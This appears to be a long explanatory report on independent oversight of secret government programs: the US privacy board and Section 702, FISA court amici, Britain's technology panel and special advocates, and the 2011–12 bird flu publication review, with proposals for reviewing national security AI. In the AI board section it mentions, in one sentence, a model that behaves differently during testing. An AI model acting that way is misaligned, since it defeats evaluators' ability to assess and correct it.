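Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Agencies also collected the messages of Americans who wrote to those foreigners, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that such contacts can be entirely innocent. The main dispute was over FBI searches of the stored messages for an American's name or email address, which critics wanted a judge to approve.

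In its first report on the program, in July 2014, the board found the core of the program lawful and valuable but thought some features, including these searches, came close to being unconstitutional. It recommended tighter rules for the FBI. Two of the five members, Medine and Patricia Wald, wanted court approval for searches about Americans but could not get a third vote.

By September 2023 all five members were new, and a majority of three recommended that Congress require court approval, with exceptions such as emergencies. The FBI would have had to show probable cause, the usual standard for a warrant, when looking for evidence of a crime. A lower standard would have applied to searches for foreign intelligence, so the proposal was only partly a warrant requirement, though people often called it one. The Biden administration opposed it. In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants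 failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

New evidence appeared between the two reports when the FBI admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) recounts. But the board's membership had also changed, and support for court approval differed by one vote between the two boards. Both times the members who wanted court approval were Democrats, and in 2023 both Republicans dissented.

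The board's votes on what the law ought to be therefore warrant some caution. Its descriptions of how the programs worked depended less on who was serving. Still, the Democratic majority publicly contradicted a Democratic president in 2014 and 2023, which is good evidence that the members were independent of the White House.

### Getting facts declassified

The board could publish a useful account of Section 702 in 2014 because it asked the intelligence agencies to declassify particular facts. Its cleared members and staff first learned how the whole program worked. They then decided which facts a reader would need to follow the analysis, and negotiated with the agencies over those. The agencies also checked drafts for mistakes and remaining secrets, but had no say over the conclusions. By the board's count, the agencies declassified more than 100 facts. The report needed no classified annex,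 so the public and Congress could read the same argument.

An official can approve the release of a single sentence more easily than a whole document, because the risk is confined to that sentence. But to request a single sentence, a person has to know what is in the document, and Protect Democracy and the 28 groups that wanted the AI review framework did not. A cleared reader could have asked for the sentence on when the 30-day review period begins, and the government would have needed a reason to hide that sentence in particular.

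Evaluators inside companies could do the same. METR could write the three or four sentences that a disputed finding depends on and ask Anthropic to clear them, instead of having Anthropic decide what to remove from a finished report.

The method depends on agencies agreeing, and in 2014 they had unusual reasons to agree. Snowden's leaks had made much of the program public, sometimes inaccurately, and the agencies wanted to correct the record. They would have less to gain from describing a program the public didn't know about.

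For a classified report to be made public, the board also has to request its declassification. In 2020 it finished a report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data, and left it classified. Travis LeBlanc, a board member, criticised the board for not seeking declassification. A proposal in Just Security would require a future AI board to request declassification every time and to challenge agencies that classify too much.

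### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official told the board's three Democrats to resign within two days or be dismissed. They refused and lost their posts. The fifth seat was already vacant, so this left only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct official business.

LeBlanc and another dismissed member, the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued in February. Trump had nominated both in 2018. They argued that Congress had deleted wording under which members served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department answered that the law did not clearly protect members from removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have created such a protection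 without saying so.

The trial judge, Reggie Walton, agreed with the two members. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that he thought dismissal at will was incompatible with a nonpartisan board of experts, even though the law did not expressly protect members from it. He reinstated them on 21 May. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order, finding that the government would probably win. It later paused the appeal to wait for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

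The trial court's order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, shows that Felten's term ended in January 2025 and that he could have stayed on for at most one more year. That year ran out while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028, but even if he won, the board would have only two members.

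### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, even though Congress had allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of these as executive. On the same day, it upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

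The privacy board investigates the government and gives advice. It has no authority over private parties and does none of the things the Court listed, so Congress may still be able to protect the board's members. However, the Court did not define the limits of executive power. LeBlanc also has to show that Congress protected him in the first place, which was never in doubt for the FTC.

On 13 November, James was still urging the appeals court to rule for the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Four days later, a panel of that court considered the removal of members of two little-known boards in light of *Slaughter*, according to Birle (*DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

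### Reports from a board of one

The board still publishes reports because a policy it adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum, lets staff continue issuing them without one. On 2 April 2026 the staff released a study of Section 702, which Congress was then deciding whether to renew. They found the program valuable and thought recent reforms were working. They also warned that FBI agents might now be searching its data for information about Americans too rarely, and so missing threats. Nextgov reports more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

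Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described it as a detailed picture of the program that could help undecided members of Congress. Both may be right, since staff with clearances can describe a program accurately even though nobody on the board was in a position to dissent. Williams also published an article that year urging Congress to renew Section 702, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. In 2014 and 2023, by contrast, readers could compare the majority's case with a minority's and see where people with the same access disagreed.

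The staff still criticise agencies. A later report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on how the bureau used its resources. But this is a criticism of management, which is much easier for an administration to accept than a finding that it is breaking the law.

The April report did not lead to a renewal of Section 702 before it lapsed on 12 June. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance could continue under a one-year court approval reportedly given in March. One of the bills to revive Section 702 would require warrants for searches about Americans.

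### A similar board for AI

During the Biden administration, which had issued rules for the government's use of AI but exempted national security systems, Just Security proposed using the board as a model for overseeing those systems. Under the proposal, Congress would enlarge the privacy board or create a new one to cover all national security AI, not only systems used against terrorism. The board would review each system from the decision to build it onwards, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Agencies would have to tell the board about every system they had or planned. The board could examine training data, test procedures and the models themselves, and would need a way to get information from the companies that built them.

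The existing board would be far too small for this. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist, and an annual budget of $12.3 million. By then it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups. Most members had stayed about three years, and vacancies had often left it without a quorum. Just Security proposes full-time members, higher pay for specialists and a committee of outside technical experts.

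METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff required. It answered one question about one company and would have taken one person, such as the privacy board's single technologist, roughly 27 weeks. Once they had clearances, ten technologists each working 46 weeks a year could complete about 17 such studies annually.

Some of the most useful questions can be answered with fewer specialists. The board tested the phone program by reading case files and asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. Lawyers and investigators could do the same for an AI system that flags travellers or suggests targets. But they could not tell whether the model had learned to behave differently during testing. Speed is also a problem for any board of this kind. The phone study took about seven months, and an agency might replace the model under review in that time.

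### Whether removable members can be independent

The strongest objection to the proposal comes from what happened after Just Security published it. A president who can dismiss a board's members can silence the board when its findings are inconvenient. The possibility of dismissal may also lead members who want to keep their seats to soften a report. The president can also leave seats empty by not nominating anyone.

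The privacy board's own history shows that the objection does not always hold. The law never expressly protected its members from removal, yet in 2014 they called a sitting president's program illegal and kept their jobs. They also had little to lose financially, since most earned their living elsewhere. But at that time no president had dismissed members for belonging to the other party, and future members will know that it can happen.

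Congress could explicitly protect the members of an AI board from dismissal. Whether that protection would survive *Slaughter* may depend on the board's powers. A board that only reviewed agencies and gave advice would have the best chance. If Congress also let the board issue its own subpoenas to AI companies, a court could more easily conclude that it exercised executive power, and the president could then dismiss its members. Sending subpoenas through the attorney general avoids some of that risk, but the attorney general works for the president.

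The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency can act. Such rules restrain an agency that a president wants to use, but they are much less helpful for a watchdog, because the president may be content for it to do nothing. LeBlanc and Felten alleged that they were dismissed partly to deny the board a quorum.

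Congress could keep the president from removing the reviewers by putting them in its own branch. The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, Congress's audit office, who serves a 15-year term. GAO already employs technologists and publishes most of its work. But it can struggle to get access to secret information, as its trouble with the CIA's accounts showed. Congress would have to give an AI unit there a clear right to see classified systems, and the agencies would probably resist.

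## Cleared lawyers and technologists who advise surveillance judges

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can only recommend changes, but the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse to let the government use a surveillance method. Since 2015 the judges have been able to consult a pool of cleared outsiders before they decide. An outsider who persuades a judge can change a secret program even if the agency running it disagrees. In Britain, a panel of scientists advises the judge who oversees the intelligence agencies.

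### Who can advise the American court

The chief justice picks the court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts. They normally hear only from the government, because warning a suspected spy about a wiretap would defeat its purpose. Hearing one side does more harm when a judge is deciding what a law means for everyone than when the application concerns one suspect. In the telephone records case, nobody was there to argue for a narrower meaning of "relevant". *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama summarizing the worry that a judge who hears one side may tilt "too far in favor of security".

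The 2015 law that ended bulk collection also created a pool of amici curiae, or "friends of the court", who advise judges without being parties to the case. Under the statute, copied in PolicyRisk's *Designation of judges*, amici must be eligible for access to classified information and have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. The court's presiding judges choose at least five and can take suggestions from anyone.

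The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists six lawyers and four technologists. Laura Donohue of Georgetown is the only one listed with a university, and none is listed with a civil liberties group. Some have worked inside the agencies, including David Kris, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, and Ben Johnson, who was a computer scientist at the NSA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Amici are still more independent of the agencies than most cleared advisers, because judges select them and can pay or remove them.

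### When the court must appoint one

When the judge thinks an application raises a new or important question about what the law means, the judge must either appoint an amicus or formally find that doing so would be inappropriate. The judge may also appoint one in any other case, and can choose someone from outside the pool. The main weakness is that the judge decides what counts as new, and no outsider knows about the application in time to disagree.

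The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many appointments were made, who was appointed and how often the court found an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 the court and its review court made seven appointments of five people and never found an appointment inappropriate. Two of the seven were for the same case, so amici took part in at most six cases. The court received 352 applications that year, not counting its reviews of Section 702, the program for collecting foreigners' communications. Most applications concern particular targets and probably raise no new legal question, so the low number of appointments is not alarming in itself.

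An amicus can see the applications, precedents and other materials that the court considers relevant to her task. She can see classified material only as far as national security allows, and the government can withhold privileged information from her. The judge can also talk to the government without her.

The adviser has no right to appeal. The government can take a refused application to a three-judge court of review, but an approved application goes further only if the court that approved it decides that a legal question deserves review. A mistake in the government's favour is therefore less likely to be corrected than a mistake against it.

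### A proposal that became an FBI rule

In one case, an argument from an amicus brief became practice. In March 2018 the government asked the court to renew its approval of Section 702. According to *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2019), from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, the court extended its own deadline so that amici could take part. The court had reports that FBI staff were misusing their power to search the collected messages for information about Americans. Searches had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but some staff had misunderstood or misapplied that standard, occasionally in searches covering large numbers of people.

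In their *FISC Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2018), filed on 31 May, the amici pointed out that the proposed rules restricted the FBI less than the other agencies. They wanted FBI staff to write down the facts justifying a search about an American before reading the messages the search found. In October the court held that the FBI's procedures, as staff had applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It suggested that the amici's proposal would fix the problem.

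The government appealed, and the amici defended the ruling before the court of review. In July 2019 that court agreed that the FBI had to record which of its search terms concerned Americans, but it did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional. The FBI could have tried to fix only the record-keeping, but it also adopted the written justification. The surveillance court approved the new procedures on 4 September, 15 months after the brief.

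The amici's influence on the rule is fairly clear, because the court named their proposal as a remedy and the FBI adopted something very close to it. But the amici did not uncover the misuse, which the government itself had reported to the court. The rule also did not stop the misuse, since the FBI later ran improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Congress went further in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), which required FBI staff to write down the factual basis for a search before running it.

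### Cases where the influence is harder to see

Four later decisions also involved amici.

| Decision | Amici | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020, on a new interpretation of the "facilities" the government may monitor | David Kris and Ben Johnson | Court granted the application |
| January 2025, on a classified FBI surveillance technique | One, not named in the official announcement | Court refused to allow it |
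| February 2025, on using Section 702 against drug trafficking | Amy Jeffress and Kirby Mayo | Court found NSA and CIA procedures inadequate, then approved amended ones |
| March 2025, on renewing the rest of Section 702 | Amy Jeffress and Kirby Mayo | Court approved it |

The judges may have reached the two decisions against the government without help from amici. ODNI (2025) announced the January refusal without describing what the amicus had argued, and its announcement of the drug trafficking ruling does not mention the amici.

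The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows more clearly how amici work. The court appointed Jeffress and Mayo on 21 January and asked them specific questions, mainly about how far the government could go in collecting information on drugs. They filed their brief three weeks later, the government replied nine days after that, and the court ruled on 18 March, the last day the law allowed. The amici said that a set of revisions to the agencies' procedures raised no statutory concerns, and the court agreed.

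They may well have been right, as the revisions were small. But the law asks amici to argue for privacy only "as appropriate", so they are advisers who sometimes oppose the government but are not required to. When they agree with it, the judge hears nobody on the other side. In 2015, Congress considered and rejected a permanent advocate for the other side.

### What Congress changed in 2024

The 2024 Act made amici more common but narrowed their role. The court must now appoint at least one whenever it reviews Section 702 procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. Where practicable, that person should know about both civil liberties and intelligence collection. The court must normally rule within 60 days of the government's submission. In 2018, the amici alone had nearly two months to prepare their brief after the court extended its own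 deadline.

The Act also limits amici to "the specific issues identified by the court". An amicus who notices a serious problem outside those issues has no clear right to raise it, but she could presumably ask the judge to add it. Her privacy arguments are now supposed to concern "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, though most people targeted under Section 702 are foreigners abroad.

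When the government wants to monitor an American, the presiding judge must now also assign at least one attorney to review the application and write an analysis of its evidence and weaknesses. The judge handling the application must consider the attorney's recommendation. This review could catch ordinary factual errors that an amicus, appointed to discuss a new legal question, would never see.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, so the duty to appoint amici for its reviews may have little effect until Congress revives the program.

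### How much the public learns

The public learns about amici's work mainly through the court's opinions. Officials must review significant opinions for declassification, and in the cases above the public waited about six months to a year. The opinions are often informative even with redactions, because officials can release legal reasoning more safely than details of a target or technique.

The delay can still keep an opinion out of the debate it would have informed. In May 2026, while Congress was arguing over Section 702, The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court had ordered agencies to redesign the filter tools they used to sort through the data. The opinion was still secret, but members of Congress had received the administration's unclassified talking points about it, which any amicus in the case could not have corrected in public.

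### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to authorise interception or hacking generally needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner heads the judicial commissioners and oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers. The Act requires the Commissioner to have a Technology Advisory Panel.

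The Commissioner appoints the panel's members, who have mostly been scientists and engineers from outside the agencies. The statistician Bernard Silverman was its first chair, and Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, later succeeded him. The panel advises on how changing technology affects the use of surveillance powers and how to use those powers with less intrusion into privacy. Members can require agencies to give them the documents and information they need.

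Unlike American amici, the panel can advise the Commissioner on these subjects without being asked. An amicus gets her questions from a judge, who may not understand the technology well enough to ask the right ones. If an agency replaced a keyword search with a machine learning model, a computer scientist might see that the old safeguards no longer worked before any lawyer thought to ask.

The panel must report on its work to the Commissioner every year and send a copy to the government, but it has no separate duty to report to the public. The Commissioner's annual report must cover the panel's work, though the prime minister can leave out material that would harm national security. The law does not require the Commissioner to publish the panel's advice or explain any decision to reject it. Outsiders can therefore read about the panel's general activities but usually not its advice on a particular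 system.

AI is a partial exception because some of the guidance is general enough to publish. The panel has produced a public aid for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate, meaning that its purpose justifies the intrusion. Calder had also examined the problem in a 2023 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald. If software scans a million messages and shows an analyst ten of them, it is unclear whether the agency has intruded on a million people or a handful. Academics and campaigners can debate that question without knowing what the software is designed to find, but they would need secret information to judge whether a particular program is proportionate.

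### Special advocates and the people they represent

Neither an amicus nor a member of the British panel has a client. British special advocates are security-cleared barristers who represent the interests of a particular person. Their experience shows what happens when a representative knows secrets that the person does not.

Parliament created the role of special advocate in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had no adequate way for a person to challenge a deportation ordered on national security grounds. The government can now rely on secret evidence in such cases. The tribunal excludes the person and his own lawyers from the closed part of the hearing, but the special advocate stays. She can cross-examine the government's witnesses, challenge its conclusions and argue that it should disclose more.

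Before the cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence, she can talk freely to the person whose interests she represents, but neither of them knows what they need to discuss. Afterwards, she generally needs the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with him, and the government can object to her request. He can still write to her, but she can do little more than acknowledge the letter. Suppose the secret evidence places him at a meeting in Leeds on 4 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but she can't ask him, and he doesn't know that the date matters.

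In 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on this problem in a case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources secret, but it could not win with only a general accusation backed by secret evidence. If it would not disclose the essential allegation, it had to drop that part of its case. Courts have not extended this minimum to every kind of case. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that it did not automatically apply to a Home Office employee who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination.

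### What this means for a delegate on an AI panel

Suppose a digital rights group nominates one of its staff to a cleared panel on military AI. If she accepts a targeting model after seeing how well it performs, she can't explain why to her colleagues, so they can't tell her what she has missed. Officials may mention that the group had a seat on the panel, even though the group can't know whether it agrees with what she did there. If she votes against the model, the group can't use her reasons in its campaign.

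The problem is smaller if she serves openly as an individual expert. American amici work on that basis, and nobody assumes that Donohue speaks for Georgetown. But an individual expert owes no explanation to a group that wants representation. The group could also give her detailed written instructions before she sees anything secret. It could list the evidence that would change its mind, such as a higher error rate for one ethnic group.

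An agreed unclassified summary helps if it contains facts that a colleague could dispute. It would be very useful to report that "the model wrongly identified civilians in 2 percent of test images, all taken in daylight," because someone without a clearance could immediately ask about night operations. The delegate could put that question to the officials without telling anyone the answer. A summary saying only that "the panel examined the model and was satisfied with its safeguards" would be almost worthless.

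The best time to agree on the terms is before the delegate joins. The panel's rules could require a summary within, say, 30 days of each review, let the delegate propose the summary's factual sentences, and allow her to state publicly that she dissented. Officials would still have the final say over what was secret. In the control order cases, a judge could make the government choose between disclosing an allegation and abandoning it, but nobody could do this for an AI panel unless Congress or Parliament provided for it. A summary also could not help much when the disputed fact is itself secret, for example if the model works only because of a weakness in an enemy's radar.

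### Whether an opponent or a panel finds more errors

No study appears to have compared how many mistakes appointed opponents and advisory panels find in the same secret decisions. The available evidence comes from separate cases, and most of the papers in those cases are still secret.

The 2018 case is good evidence that having someone argue the other side can improve a decision. The FBI had to answer the amici's argument before judges who could reject its procedures, and the amici could return to defend their position on appeal. When the court finds a defect in Section 702 procedures, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop using the affected authority. The court must also give written reasons. JASON had nothing comparable when it advised on plutonium, and neither does Britain's panel.

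Panels and other investigators have a stronger record of finding facts, as the privacy board showed with the telephone program and METR with Anthropic's employee survey. These reviewers could investigate for months, whereas Jeffress and Mayo had three weeks and a list of questions. Panels can also get procedures changed without a dispute. According to the March 2025 opinion, the agencies revised their rules on communications between lawyers and clients because the privacy board recommended it.

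The court also catches many problems without outsiders. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches in 2025. The court modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, for a total of 39 percent. Amici probably took part in few of these, since they are rarely appointed. An opponent therefore adds least to routine checking, which skilled staff can do, and most where the government's legal argument sounds convincing and nobody else has a reason to challenge it.

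For a secret decision about an AI model, the most promising order would be a panel first and an opponent afterwards. Technologists would examine the tests, with time to ask their own questions. A cleared opponent would then use their findings to argue against approval before an official who had to rule and give reasons. Using both would cost more and take longer than either method alone, so it would suit a lasting decision, such as letting a model select targets, better than every update to a commercial model. It would not work under the 2024 limit on amici, because the opponent would have to be free to raise anything the technologists found.

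## Outside review of dangerous and secret biological research

Outside experts on dangerous biology have often been consulted much later than the advisers who help surveillance judges, who normally see a program before the court approves it. In 2011 the US government asked an advisory board about two bird flu papers after the experiments had ended and the manuscripts were already with two journals. Classified biodefence research may never produce a paper, and the public learned of three such projects in 2001 only because reporters uncovered them.

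### The biosecurity board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) since 2005 on "dual use" research, meaning legitimate biology that somebody could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the health secretary could appoint up to 25 voting members from fields including virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Every member had to hold a clearance at Secret level or higher. Members served as individual experts, not as delegates of an organisation.

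The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds medical research, manages the board. An NIH employee calls its meetings and approves every agenda. NIH had also funded both bird flu studies and some board members' research. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from Nature, reported that observers wondered whether members would dare to vote against their funder. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted the thought had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute behind the studies, called the idea of revenge "preposterous".

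### The advice to withhold details

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with cases confirmed by the World Health Organization (WHO). Nobody knew whether it could spread easily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans. The results could help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but an attacker might also use them to cause one.

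On 12 October 2011 eight board members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The other members soon joined in. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, they unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended a restriction before. Its members explained in an article, reproduced in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they considered the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude".

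HHS accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December. But it could only ask the journals to comply, much as the voluntary review of cryptography papers had relied on researchers' consent. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, note that HHS had tried to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper in 2005, but the journal published it anyway. This time both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, also began a 60-day pause on this type of experiment. The pause eventually lasted a year.

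### The sharing system that nobody built

The board expected the government to set up a secure way of giving the details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need, and officials said in December that they were working on one. By March they had concluded that they could not set one up, at least not quickly.

Export control law was a large part of the problem. The law normally exempts basic research, but only if researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to hold back their methods, they lost the exemption, and American and Dutch export controls made it illegal to send the details abroad without a licence. According to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), officials had to obtain licences so that foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies.

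Freedom of information laws might also have forced other countries to release the details. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed to share flu virus samples in return for a share of the benefits of research on them. Countries that had supplied samples could see American secrecy as breaking that agreement and stop sending more. Gottron and Shea add that nobody had decided who would store the restricted information, who would qualify to see it or what would happen to a scientist who passed it on. They thought the government could perhaps solve these problems with enough money, since it already vets researchers who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

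A government that wants structured access as a compromise between secrecy and publication therefore has to build the system before it needs it. AI companies could face the same problem. The Commerce Department has already applied export controls to Anthropic's models, so a company that shared dangerous findings only with selected researchers might need permission for each foreign researcher.

### The second vote

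In February 2012 WHO brought together a small group, mostly academic flu researchers, who recommended publishing both papers in full. At the meeting, Kawaoka and Fouchier explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, a point some readers of the first drafts had not understood. Both then revised their papers, and NIH asked the board to consider the new versions.

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the revised papers in silence, with about 60 officials and others looking on. They then questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told them that legal barriers ruled out a selective sharing system in the near future. The members could therefore recommend only that a paper be published in full or not at all.

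The board (NSABB) voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's data would be of direct use to an attacker, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of them. NIH Director Francis Collins accepted the majority's advice three weeks later (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after a separate delay over Dutch export controls.

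It is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed members' minds and how much the narrower choice did. The board listed its reasons without ranking them. It called a sharing system a critical need but did not cite the lack of one as a reason for its new advice, though Imperiale told reporters that the lack had mattered. The outsiders voted independently, but officials had removed the option of controlled access, which the acting chair, Paul Keim, said he and several others would still have preferred.

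### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a letter that Michael Osterholm had written to NIH. Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He wrote that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. CIDRAP News set out his objections in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Nature also reported his main accusation.

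He objected mainly that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody from frontline bird flu control had assessed the claim that publication would help surveillance. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard, partly because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. He also warned that Fouchier had newer results that would soon raise the same questions.

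Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw the board, replied that staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had no record of Osterholm commenting or proposing any speakers, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that officials from WHO and the Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance and control, and that the board's own members were impartial experts. She could not discuss the briefing's content, but said many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful".

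Patterson's argument about procedure was stronger, because Osterholm shares some responsibility for the draft agenda if he said nothing about it. But she did not really answer his point about interested experts, since impartial members can still depend on technical witnesses who are not impartial. Two other dissenters partly supported him. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that the process had felt unbalanced and that he had not had time to assess new data that no one had peer reviewed. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, thought the letter made valid points.

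Outsiders cannot settle the argument over the briefing, because two people who knew its contents described it in opposite terms and neither could give an example. An unclassified list of the questions it covered would have let readers check whether it dealt with accidents as well as terrorism.

NIH at first refused to give journalists Patterson's reply, and released it only after sharing it with Congress, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). In July 2014 NIH ended the service of nearly half the board's members. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that the members were told in a Sunday night email that suggested the news might be welcome. NIH called this routine rotation and said it had already renewed the members' terms several times. Imperiale, who had voted for publication, was among those who left, so the departures do not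 look like simple revenge on the dissenters.

### What has become of the board

In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to write stricter rules for funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger traits. NIH suspended funding for such projects in June. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August, called the delay very disappointing.

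The board appears to have had little part in this. In September 2026, its official NIH web page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, listed no meeting after November 2024 and still showed a charter due to expire in April 2026 unless the department renewed it. Of the 16 members that NSABB (2022) recorded at a February 2022 meeting, five remained, and nobody had joined.

| | 2012 | Latest position |
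|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 18 took part in the March vote | 5 on the roster in September 2026 |
| Clearance | Secret or higher for every member | No requirement in the 2024 charter |
| Estimated staff support | 4 full-time posts | One-fifth of a post in the 2024 charter |

Officials have also asked the board to recommend how to test whether AI models can help with dangerous biology, and when to offer structured access to such models instead of releasing them. A law requires the board to exist, but the board has only five members and a fifth of an assistant's time, so it is unlikely to get far with this work.

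NIH has consulted the public directly on biosafety, a related subject. It held six regional listening sessions before publishing a draft policy in August 2026, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave people two months to respond.

### Three secret projects

The bird flu studies were unclassified, and Fouchier had described his at a scientific conference before the board saw it. Outsiders had no similar notice of the projects that The New York Times revealed on 4 September 2001.

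- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how well the original would have worked. It did not fill the model with a live agent.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless microbes.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine still worked.

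The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty created no inspectorate, so each government mostly judges its own compliance. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) describes the area between banned and permitted work as "gray" and "wide".

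Only government insiders had compared the three projects with the treaty, and they disagreed about the bomb. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the work was defensive and therefore legal. Other officials objected that the treaty makes no exception for building a weapon for defensive purposes. The lawyers could reply that a model bomb nobody intends to use is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Both readings are reasonable, and an outside treaty lawyer could have debated them without knowing how the bomb worked. But the dispute began only after the CIA had finished its tests.

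In response to the newspaper's report, the Pentagon confirmed the anthrax plan the same day and said it would complete a legal review and consult Congress before going ahead. The attacks of 11 September came a week later, followed by the anthrax letters, and the country became far more interested in having biodefence than in supervising it.

### Compliance review at Homeland Security

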